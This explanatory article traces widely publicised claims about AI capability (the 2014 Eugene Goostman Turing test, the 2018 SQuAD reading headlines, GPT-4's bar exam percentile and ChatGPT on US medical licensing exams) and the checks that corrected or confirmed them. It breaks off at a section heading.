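# Viral claims about what AI can do, and what happened when they were checked

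## What a capability claim is and the stages it passes through

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a particular thing, usually at a stated level compared with people. These claims became common in the news after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns the patterns of language from huge amounts of text and then generates text). Within months, newspapers had reported that AI could pass the bar exam, a medical licensing exam and a programming interview at Google. Some of these claims held up when researchers checked them. Others were false, or were true only under conditions that the headlines left out. Claims that AI *cannot* do something have had similarly mixed results, and later models have made many claims of both kinds out of date.

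### The parts of a claim

Checking the claim that "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" requires knowing which system took the exam, what the tasks were, how the answers were scored, which people the system was compared with, and what the test conditions were. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) divide evaluations up along similar lines in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They want the description of a system to include its settings, any extra tools, and how much text or how many queries it is allowed, as well as its name and version number.

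The task and the scoring rule usually come together in a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems on which an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, the task and the score together stand for a broader ability, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements, when in practice they are inferring an ability from the score, usually without stating their assumptions.

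Validity is how well a test score predicts the real ability that people take it to show. AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score there is poor evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. When researchers tried models on new questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

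A model's percentile is the share of a comparison group, the people it is ranked against, who scored below it. A chess program that beats nine in ten members of a school club is at the 90th percentile there but might be near the bottom among grandmasters. Much of the argument over GPT-4's bar exam result was about who else had taken the exam. A preprint is a paper that researchers post publicly before peer review, such as *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), by Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot. Claims and corrections often first appear as preprints, so readers can't assume that outside reviewers have vetted either.

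Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 32% of the papers included a human baseline, 53% gave at least some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These figures are rough because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. They cover peer-reviewed benchmarks and exclude tests that companies publish on their own.

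### The stages

A claim that attracts attention tends to go through five stages.

1. Someone makes the first statement, in a press release, a preprint or a social media post.
2. The claim spreads. Outlets and individuals repeat it in shorter and shorter forms, and the test conditions are an easy thing to cut.
3. Somebody checks it. That can mean running the test again, but it may only take reading the questions or ringing up the people who wrote them.
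4. A correction appears, meaning any later public finding that the claim was false, overstated, or true only under conditions the claim left out.
5. Later models come along and overtake the claim, the correction, or both. To overtake a statement is to make it out of date.

Many claims skip a stage. Nobody checks most of the small ones, and claims that survive the check need no correction. The check can also come before the claim, as it did in 2018. Whether a correction reaches the people who saw the original claim is a separate question, with its own research on how news spreads. The fifth stage is also distinct from the fourth, because a claim that was false when someone made it stays false about that system, even if a system ten years later can do the task.

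All of this is older than ChatGPT, as two cases from the previous decade show.

### Eugene Goostman, 2014

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. To avoid having to define "think", he proposed an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. According to Communications of the ACM, a machine in this game exchanges typed messages with a human interrogator and tries to convince the interrogator that it is human.

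On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading ran a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges took part, and in each five-minute session a judge typed to a person and a program at the same time. Five programs competed, including Eugene Goostman, which simulated a 13-year-old boy. A third of the judges took it for human. The next day the university announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Under the organisers' rule, a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time.

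News outlets around the world covered the story. Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) presents the pass as fact, starting with the headline.

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, published the most thorough check, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), two days after the announcement. His main objection is to the scoring rule. In Turing's test, as Shieber reads it, judges must do no better than chance at spotting the machine, and these judges were right almost 70% of the time. The 30% figure seems to come from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Shieber takes that as a forecast about a much easier game. This seems right, because Turing was guessing how far programs would get by the end of the century,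 and a guess about progress is an odd basis for a pass mark. The conditions also made the test easier for the machine. One judge told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations and that the system responded slowly, which left perhaps four or five exchanges with each partner.

The persona also helped. Eugene's creator, Vladimir Veselov, openly said in the press release that the boy's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything." Outside the contest, the effect wore off quickly. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a transcript in which he asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and it put off choosing and changed the subject. When asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" According to Imperial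 College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, 48% of psychiatrists mistook the chatbot PARRY for a person with schizophrenia in 1972, so by the University of Reading's rule, a program had already passed the test 42 years earlier.

New Atlas (2014) changed the wording of its story on 10 June and added a note on the controversy. The University of Reading amended its press release only to call Eugene a computer programme rather than a "supercomputer", and left in place the claim that it had passed the Turing test.

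By January 2025 several researchers had announced that large language models passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues ran Turing's three-player game with no time limit, found that only one participant misidentified the model, and called the claims premature. In May 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a model side by side and then had to pick the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it didn't. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

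By the 2014 rule, that 36% would have been a pass. Jones and Bergen did not count it as one, because a model that is hard to tell from a person should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with a persona did pass by this stricter standard. That doesn't flatly contradict the result of Temtsin and colleagues, who set no time limit, but judges still struggled in a second experiment with games of up to fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, the same as in the five-minute games. So the 2014 claim was false, and the later claim that language models can pass is true, at least for conversations of up to fifteen minutes. The harder question now is what a pass shows, because Bergen has come to think the test mostly measures how humanlike a system seems.

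### The reading-test headlines, 2018

The second case centered on *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The exact match score counts an answer only if it is identical to one a worker gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

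On 11 January 2018, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on exact match, 0.136 points above the human score of 82.304. Rajpurkar and colleagues had set aside a tenth of the articles for testing, so that margin is roughly fifteen questions. Microsoft's system scored 82.650, a result that became final a day later.

In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension." Microsoft was a little more careful, announcing a system that could match a person at answering questions about a document. The press was less careful. The Bloomberg story that ran as Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that the model answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the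 whole collection, most of which is training material. As with Eugene Goostman, though, the overstatement began before the press coverage, in the Alibaba scientist's statement.

Criticism came the same day. The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who warned of "grossly misleading reports" and objected that the test only shows machines can highlight relevant passages. Later that month Percy Liang, one of the test's makers, told The Verge that even elementary school reading comprehension was harder, because it includes questions about why someone did something. The text of the Verge article is at Downes.ca.

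The human score was the weakest part of the comparison. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human answer and marked it against the others. When the answers differed, it was mostly over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an example in which one worker put the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh", two put "Scottish Parliament building", and the human score went down. The workers had about 24 seconds for each answer and were paid six cents. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar Ilan University, told The Verge that the human evaluation was meant to judge the quality of the dataset, not the abilities of the humans. A model trained on tens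 of thousands of sample answers presumably also had an advantage in guessing how much of a phrase to include.

The best evidence against the headlines had been published six months earlier. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. A passage about the quarterback John Elway, who was 38 at one Super Bowl, got an extra line about a Jeff Dean who wore jersey number 37 in a "Champ Bowl", and a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across 16 systems, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. With one such sentence, picked at random, people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The 16 did not include the Alibaba or Microsoft systems of January 2018, so this is indirect evidence about those two. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged a similar weakness. In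 the Associated Press story *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), their system named the wrong American football player as the one with the most interceptions because it could not work out that seven is more than four. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that computers were "still a long way" from reading as people do.

The narrow claim, that both systems beat the published human score on exact match, was still true. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced a harder version of the test that June, accepts this result. The new version added questions that the passage does not answer, along with plausible wrong answers, so a system had to recognise when not to answer. Within about three years, systems had passed the human score on this version too. On Stanford University's leaderboard, the top system of June 2021 has an exact-match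 score of 90.9, against 86.8 for people, and it also leads on F1.

### The choice of cases

Like these two cases, each claim in the following sections spread widely, has a documented check, and is old enough that we can see what later models could do. The cases are useful for studying how claims go wrong or turn out right, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all AI claims are false. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, true and unsurprising claims are rarely checked, and the newest claims are excluded because their outcome is still unknown.

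## GPT-4 and the bar exam

In most of the United States, law graduates must pass a licensing test called the bar exam before they can practise. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes. It takes twelve hours over two days and has 400 points. Multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, six essays 120, and two longer tasks 80. In the longer tasks, candidates use a packet of materials to draft a document such as a legal memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, most commonly 270.

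Before GPT-4 came out, two law professors tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) reported that it got 50.3% right with the best prompt and settings, where guessing would get 25%. That wasn't enough to pass, though it reached a passing rate in evidence and torts. They predicted that a language model would pass the section in the near future, and one did about three months later.

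OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. In the same sentence as the top-10% figure, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 is less capable than humans in many real-world situations, but the headlines left that out. The Forbes headline, "GPT-4 Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar", also wrongly described the test takers as lawyers.

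A day after the launch, Katz's university, Illinois Tech, said in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), that the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The legal press also covered the result, for example in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. By the end of the year, US Chief Justice John Roberts had also mentioned AI passing the bar exam.

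LawSites (2023) reported that Katz and Bommarito ran the new test with Casetext, a legal AI company that was selling a new GPT-4-based assistant, CoCounsel. Two of the study's four authors worked at Casetext. The company later promoted the result by listing its media coverage, from the Wall Street Journal to *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*. It described the study as a deep dive on GPT-4's 90th-percentile score, though the draft paper barely mentions percentiles.

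### How GPT-4 took the exam

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues published the final version of the study a year later as *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). For the multiple-choice half, they used a full-length practice exam made of official past questions. They asked GPT-4 to rank its top three answers to each question, sometimes with a justification, and repeated the exam 18 times with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, against 68% for the students in the examiners' data. It beat those students in five of the seven subjects and trailed them in constitutional law and torts.

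For the written half of the exam, the researchers used the July 2022 questions. They gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of them, a law professor and a practising lawyer, agreed on scores by comparing its answers with sample "good" answers that state examiners had published. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the longer tasks. Its mistakes included miscalculating who should get what from an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find very hard.

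GPT-4 scored 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the longer tasks, a total of 297. OpenAI's total of 298 includes the same 140 points for writing and one more for multiple choice. The 140 is GPT-4's average written grade, 4.2 out of 6, converted directly to a share of the 200 points available. In a real exam, examiners rescale the written scores to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so a raw average of 4.2 could have come out above or below 140.

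Contamination does not seem to explain GPT-4's bar exam result. OpenAI searched the model's training data for the test questions and found none of them. Outsiders cannot check this, because the company published no details of how it built the dataset.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The score has a documented method behind it, but the percentile had almost none. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, looked for the percentile's source and posted his findings in May 2023, about two months after the claim, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2023). A revised version appeared the next spring in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

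*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) starts with OpenAI's report. In an appendix, OpenAI explains the percentiles for several of the other exams and attributes the rest to official score distributions, with references. None of those references covers the Uniform Bar Exam, because its examiners do not publish percentiles. States generally report only how many people passed.

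The other possible source was the March 2023 draft of Katz and Bommarito's paper. The draft compares GPT-4's score with the average candidate's. According to a footnote, a chart from a recent exam, available online, would place GPT-4 at "a combined score approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers" and ChatGPT below the 10th. OpenAI's "about the 10th percentile" for GPT-3.5 looks like a loose version of the ChatGPT figure, since the chart Martínez used puts GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 2nd percentile.

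Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) traced the chart to the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Illinois was unusual in publishing percentile charts, and it stopped that July, when it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam. Because its older exam was similar, people had been using the charts to estimate their percentile on the uniform one.

Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates made its result look better, because they tend to score lower than July candidates. Most law students graduate in spring and take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The state's pass rate in February 2023 was 43%, compared with 68% in July. The median February candidate on the chart scored about 264, which is below the pass mark in most states, while the median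 July candidate scored about 282.

OpenAI's other results might have made the figure look odd at the time. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the reported bar exam percentile rose by 80 points, much more than on any other test. The percentile on the LSAT, the law school admission test, rose from about the 40th to the 88th. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had not improved on the other writing tests. It stayed at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and between the 14th and 44th on Advanced Placement English Language, an exam for high school students.

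### Martínez's percentiles

Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 but changed the comparison group. He used the July 2018 chart from Illinois, then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time test takers and with the first-timers who passed. The results below also split the exam into its multiple-choice half, where he used a score of 158, and its written half, where he used 140.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
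|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. Even in the February group, its writing ranked only at the 69th percentile, so the 90th-percentile result depended on its multiple-choice answers.

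The last two rows rest on a calculation by Martínez. He started with first-timers' average multiple-choice score, which the examiners put at 143.8. Because the written half has about the same average, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He also needed the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, but nobody publishes it for first-timers.

He calculated the standard deviation from a pass rate, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The share of people who score below a given mark then determines how many standard deviations that mark is from the average. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the average and *z* that number of standard deviations, the standard deviation is (*x* − *μ*) / *z*. He used the pass mark and pass rate from New York, the state with the most candidates. The percentiles he reports imply a standard deviation of about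 35 points. New York's pass mark of 266 is 21.6 points below the average, or about 0.62 standard deviations, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 27% among first-time candidates.

With an average of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 35, GPT-4's percentiles follow in three steps.

1. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, which is 0.30 standard deviations. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.
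2. A score of 270 is 17.6 points below the average, or 0.50 standard deviations. About 31% of first-timers score lower than that and would fail in most states.
3. Without the people who failed, 69 of every 100 first-timers remain, and 31 of those 69 scored below GPT-4. That is 45%.

The paper's abstract, introduction and discussion put this last figure at the 48th percentile, but the results section and the main table of estimates give the 45th, which is correct for a score of 298. The calculation gives the 48th for a score of 300, the nearest round score in Martínez's table of percentiles. The 48th has circulated more widely than the correct figure, probably because more people read abstracts.

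The estimate combines a national average with one state's pass rate, so its standard deviation is wrong if New York's candidates differ from those in the rest of the country. Katz and colleagues write that roughly one in five people fail on their first attempt. If one in five scored below 270, the standard deviation would be about 21, and GPT-4 would be at about the 69th percentile of first-timers and the 61st of those who passed. That figure is generous to GPT-4, because the spread in the multiple-choice scores alone is nearly that large. For 298 to reach the 90th percentile of first-timers, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points. Fewer than 2% of them would then score below 270, far less than the real failure rate.

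The 15th percentile on writing is the least reliable number. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half the passing score of 270, on the assumption that they had all failed. But strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays, so some people who passed scored below 135 on writing. Martínez calls the assumption implausible, though he expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to balance out. Comparing GPT-4 with actual passers would probably put its writing a few percentile points higher, which is still low.

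Even the comparison with people who passed may overstate how well GPT-4 did. Law graduates gain nothing from a score above the pass mark, so they have little reason to prepare for one. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares them to people who need a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and don't train to run any faster.

### Whether the score was right

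Martínez also checked GPT-4's reported score of 298. He bought the same practice questions and repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, with two more temperature settings than the original study used. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original study, so the multiple-choice result holds up. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam changed with the prompt. When the prompt said only "Please answer the following question", accuracy fell to 70.9%. With several worked examples in the instructions, it rose to 79.5%. On the exam's own scale, these results are 150 and 164 points. If the written score stays at 140, the total ranges from 290 to 304, and the calculation above puts GPT-4 between about the 31st and 54th percentile of people who passed. Any single percentile for GPT-4 therefore depends on how the questions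 were asked. The original prompts scored between these two results, so OpenAI's figure was not the best that GPT-4 could do on this half of the exam.

GPT-4's score on the written half is less reliable. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide for each question. Katz and colleagues do not report using one, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland, whose examiners say the samples are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. Nobody knows what scores the samples got, so matching them does not translate into a particular score. The two authors who graded the essays were legal experts, but they do not report any training in bar exam grading, and they knew a machine had written the essays. Official graders first mark 30 practice essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each score means.

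Katz and colleagues tried to grade conservatively and showed samples to other lawyers, whose scores matched or exceeded their own. They also posted all the output online and acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process. They argue that any grading error is probably too small to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

GPT-4 scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed 112 from the written half to reach 270, which is enough to pass in most states. That takes an average of about 3.4 out of 6, and "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" reports an average of 4.2. ChatGPT's written answers, which were judged clearly worse, earned 97 points. GPT-4's would have to be nearly that bad for it to fail there.

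A small scoring error can change a percentile a lot, because many candidates have scores close together in the middle of the range. Martínez calculates that if the graders had been 9 points too generous, GPT-4's result on the written half would drop to the 24th percentile of first-timers and below the 5th percentile of people who passed. Its score on the whole exam would be 289, still about average for a first-timer.

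### The replies

Katz and Bommarito rejected the re-evaluation, telling Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and that the final version of their paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the public discussion. They called the figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back.

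Neither reason deals with the main objection. Discarding high essay scores affects the score, but Martínez used the same score to calculate his percentiles. The pandemic cannot explain the gap between February and July, because his July chart, from 2018, also predates it. The published version of their study reports 297 points in its abstract and results, and the results section describes a pass by a significant margin. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion gives a percentile for that score, and the reference list includes Martínez's preprint.

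OpenAI declined to comment to Tech Brew for *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024) and did not respond to Fast Company Middle East for *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*. When Live Science asked about the findings for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to the technical report, where OpenAI states that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center had run the exam. That doesn't explain the percentile or why OpenAI printed it in the abstract.

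Coverage of the correction also contained errors. Live Science reported that GPT-4 scored in the 48th percentile among first-time test takers, but the paper's abstract gives that figure for people who passed. Tech Brew described 297 as a multiple-choice score, although it is the total for the whole exam.

Researchers still cite both versions. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), about training a small model on bar exam questions, gives Martínez's figures of the 68th, 45th and 15th percentiles. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) repeats OpenAI's 90th percentile and warns that the model may have memorised material, but does not mention the comparison group. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) says, without qualification, that GPT-4 outperformed 90% of human test-takers.

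### Later models on law exams

Later models have ranked well above GPT-4 on multiple-choice law exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top human scorers on Indian exams, a much harder standard than a percentile among everyone who sat the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers on every multiple-choice paper. Its average lead was 14.3 points on the entrance test for postgraduate law study, and 19.8 and 25.3 points on two exams for judges in Delhi.

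Gemini did worse on written papers. Five graders marked its answers and human answers on three papers from the exam for lawyers who file cases in India's Supreme Court. All five gave the human answers a higher total, with an average of about 228 to Gemini's 203. On the advocacy and ethics paper, however, three of the five preferred Gemini's answers.

Japanese results look much worse. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), legal experts marked essay answers by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The average was 25.6 out of 100, and no answer earned the top grade, "excellent". Giving the models the relevant statutes helped Claude most, raising its score from 30.4 to 37.1. All three models were at least about a year old when the paper appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

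AI models' grades on US law school exams have risen quickly. In blind grading at the University of Minnesota, ChatGPT averaged about a C+. Martínez cites a 2023 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland in which GPT-4's grades ranged from C- in criminal law to B in tax. In 2025 the Maryland group gave o3 eight final exams, and it earned between a B and an A+. But o3 did badly on the Japanese essays, so the language, the body of law and the strictness of the graders presumably matter a great deal.

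Grading remains a weak point in this research. Having one model grade another's essays is far cheaper than hiring lawyers. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on a Polish qualifying exam for public procurement appeals, argues that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of legal argument.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes make up court decisions. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in a federal court in New York. On 1 March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. GPT-4 came out two weeks after the filing, so the lawyers had used a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, which had failed the bar exam. People often mention the case alongside GPT-4's exam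 result, as if the same system had done both.

The case is still relevant to GPT-4, because a model that passed the exam could still make the same mistake. The multiple-choice questions offer four possible answers and require no citations. The longer written tasks come with a small library of cases, and candidates are supposed to use only those. Katz and colleagues worried that GPT-4 would bring in outside law, and were surprised at how well it kept to the cases provided. In real legal research, lawyers have to find the right cases themselves, which is much of the job. The exam barely tests that skill, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model will invent a case when it can't find one.

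There are also reasons to doubt that the exam measures legal ability. It covers general principles, not the law of any particular state. Human candidates take it without books, while a model trained on huge amounts of legal text is in effect taking it open-book. Martínez thinks the essays are closest to a lawyer's daily work, and GPT-4 did worst on them.

Katz and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may still "hallucinate sources", misread facts or break ethical rules, and they recommend that a person check its work. They don't claim that passing the exam makes it a lawyer. Rob Scott, a lawyer who co-founded a legal AI company, told Tech Brew that language models were very good at summaries and outlines but often invented legal conclusions. Martínez expected AI to speed up research and find cases to cite, as long as lawyers check that the cases exist.

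## ChatGPT and medical licensing exams

About two months before OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam score, news outlets reported that ChatGPT had passed the US medical licensing exam. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the model that failed the bar exam.

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) consists of three exams that future doctors take years apart. Medical students usually take Step 1, which is mostly basic science, after two years of classes. They usually take Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), which covers diagnosing and managing patients, in their fourth year. Step 3 comes after at least six months of postgraduate training. To pass each exam, a candidate needs to answer roughly 60% of the questions correctly, and the exact share varies because the examiners adjust scores for the difficulty of each version.

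### The first test

The claim goes back to *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), by Kung, Cheatham and colleagues. Some of them worked for AnsibleHealth, an online clinic for chronic lung disease whose staff had begun using ChatGPT to write appeals to insurers and simplify radiology reports.

The real exam questions are secret, so Kung and colleagues downloaded 376 sample questions from the exam's website. They removed those with images or graphs and kept 350, although the numbers they give for the three exams add up to 343. They put each question to ChatGPT as an open-ended question, as the original multiple-choice question, and as the multiple-choice question with a request to explain the choice. Two doctors marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled their disagreements.

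ChatGPT probably hadn't seen the sample questions in training, because the organisers released them in June 2022 and its training data stopped at the end of 2021.

The result depends on how indeterminate responses, where ChatGPT did not clearly commit to an answer, are scored. In the table below, the first figure excludes them, and the figure in brackets counts them as wrong.

| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
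|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 75.0% (45.4%) | 61.5% (54.1%) | 68.8% (61.5%) |
| Multiple choice | 55.8% (36.1%) | 59.1% (56.9%) | 61.3% (55.7%) |
| Multiple choice with explanation | 64.5% (41.2%) | 52.4% (49.5%) | 65.2% (59.8%) |

Without the indeterminate answers, the scores run from 52.4% to 75.0%, and six of the nine are above 60%. If the indeterminate answers count as wrong, the scores run from 36.1% to 61.5%, and only one is above 60%.

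ChatGPT's best score, 75.0% on the open questions for Step 1, leaves out the questions it didn't clearly answer. Based on the percentages, it got 54 of the 119 questions right and 18 wrong, and gave no clear answer to the other 47, so the 75.0% is 54 out of 72. On the original multiple-choice questions for Step 1, it got 43 right and 34 wrong, with 42 unclear.

Leaving out the unclear answers is a reasonable way to measure how often ChatGPT is right when it gives a clear one. But it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would pass, because examiners mark blank answers as incorrect, and any candidate would score higher without the third of the exam they found hardest.

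Some of the unclear answers may have come from questions that ChatGPT received only in part. Kung and colleagues had 119 Step 1 questions left after they removed those with images. The exam's makers later counted 27 questions with images or other non-text material among the 120 Step 1 samples, so most of the 27 appear to have stayed in.

### "At or near" and "passes"

In their abstract, Kung and colleagues write that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams." That is a fair description of the scores that leave out unclear answers, but a generous one of the scores that include them. Later they write that its accuracy "approaches or exceeds" the threshold, and then that ChatGPT "now approaches the passing range."

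Headlines reported that ChatGPT had passed, leaving out the qualifier "near". On 19 January 2023, MedPage Today ran the headline "AI passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exam". A week later, Medscape published "AI Bot ChatGPT Passes U.S. Medical Licensing Exams without cramming—unlike students".

The researchers may share the blame with the journalists. Both headlines appeared before the journal published the study on 9 February, so they must have been based on an earlier version. The exam's makers quote Kung and colleagues as writing that ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range", but the published paper doesn't contain that phrase. It presumably comes from the earlier version, in which case the headlines condensed what the researchers had written.

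### The exam makers' own test

Five staff members at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the USMLE, ran their own test in February and March 2023, described in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023). They entered all 377 sample questions from the exam's website three times each, using a new chat each time. For the 52 questions with images or other non-text material, ChatGPT got only the text. An answer counted as correct only if ChatGPT named the right option and no other, as in the real exam.

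| Exam | Questions | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | 60.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Step 2 CK | 120 | 70.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Step 3 | 137 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

Yaneva and colleagues write that ChatGPT scored above 60% in every run except one for Step 3, but by their own figures it fell short in two runs. Their statement is true only for the questions without images.

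They conclude that ChatGPT's results look consistent with a pass on Step 1 and Step 2 CK, but they doubt that it would have passed Step 3. The Step 3 sample questions are noticeably easier than the real exam, on which they would expect at least two of the three runs to score below 60%. Step 3 also includes a computer simulation, which nobody had tested ChatGPT on.

Other tests from this period put ChatGPT both above and below the passing line. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson and colleagues report 64.4% on 87 Step 1 sample questions and 57.8% on 102 Step 2 sample questions, but only 44% and 42% on questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* used 3,000 Step 2 CK questions from the same bank, and ChatGPT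 answered 57.7% correctly. Kung and colleagues reported a Step 1 score of 36.1% on the standard multiple-choice format, well below what the other two groups got from the same public samples.

The headlines of January 2023 overstated the evidence. Better evidence later supported a weaker claim, that ChatGPT could probably pass two of the three exams by a small margin.

Barely passing is also less impressive than it sounds. According to Yaneva and colleagues, first-time candidates from accredited US medical schools score, on average, about two standard deviations above the pass mark. If their scores follow a bell curve, a candidate who barely passes is at about the 2nd percentile of that group. The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam result was about its percentile, but the claim that ChatGPT had passed was enough for a headline without one.

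### Which objections were about ChatGPT

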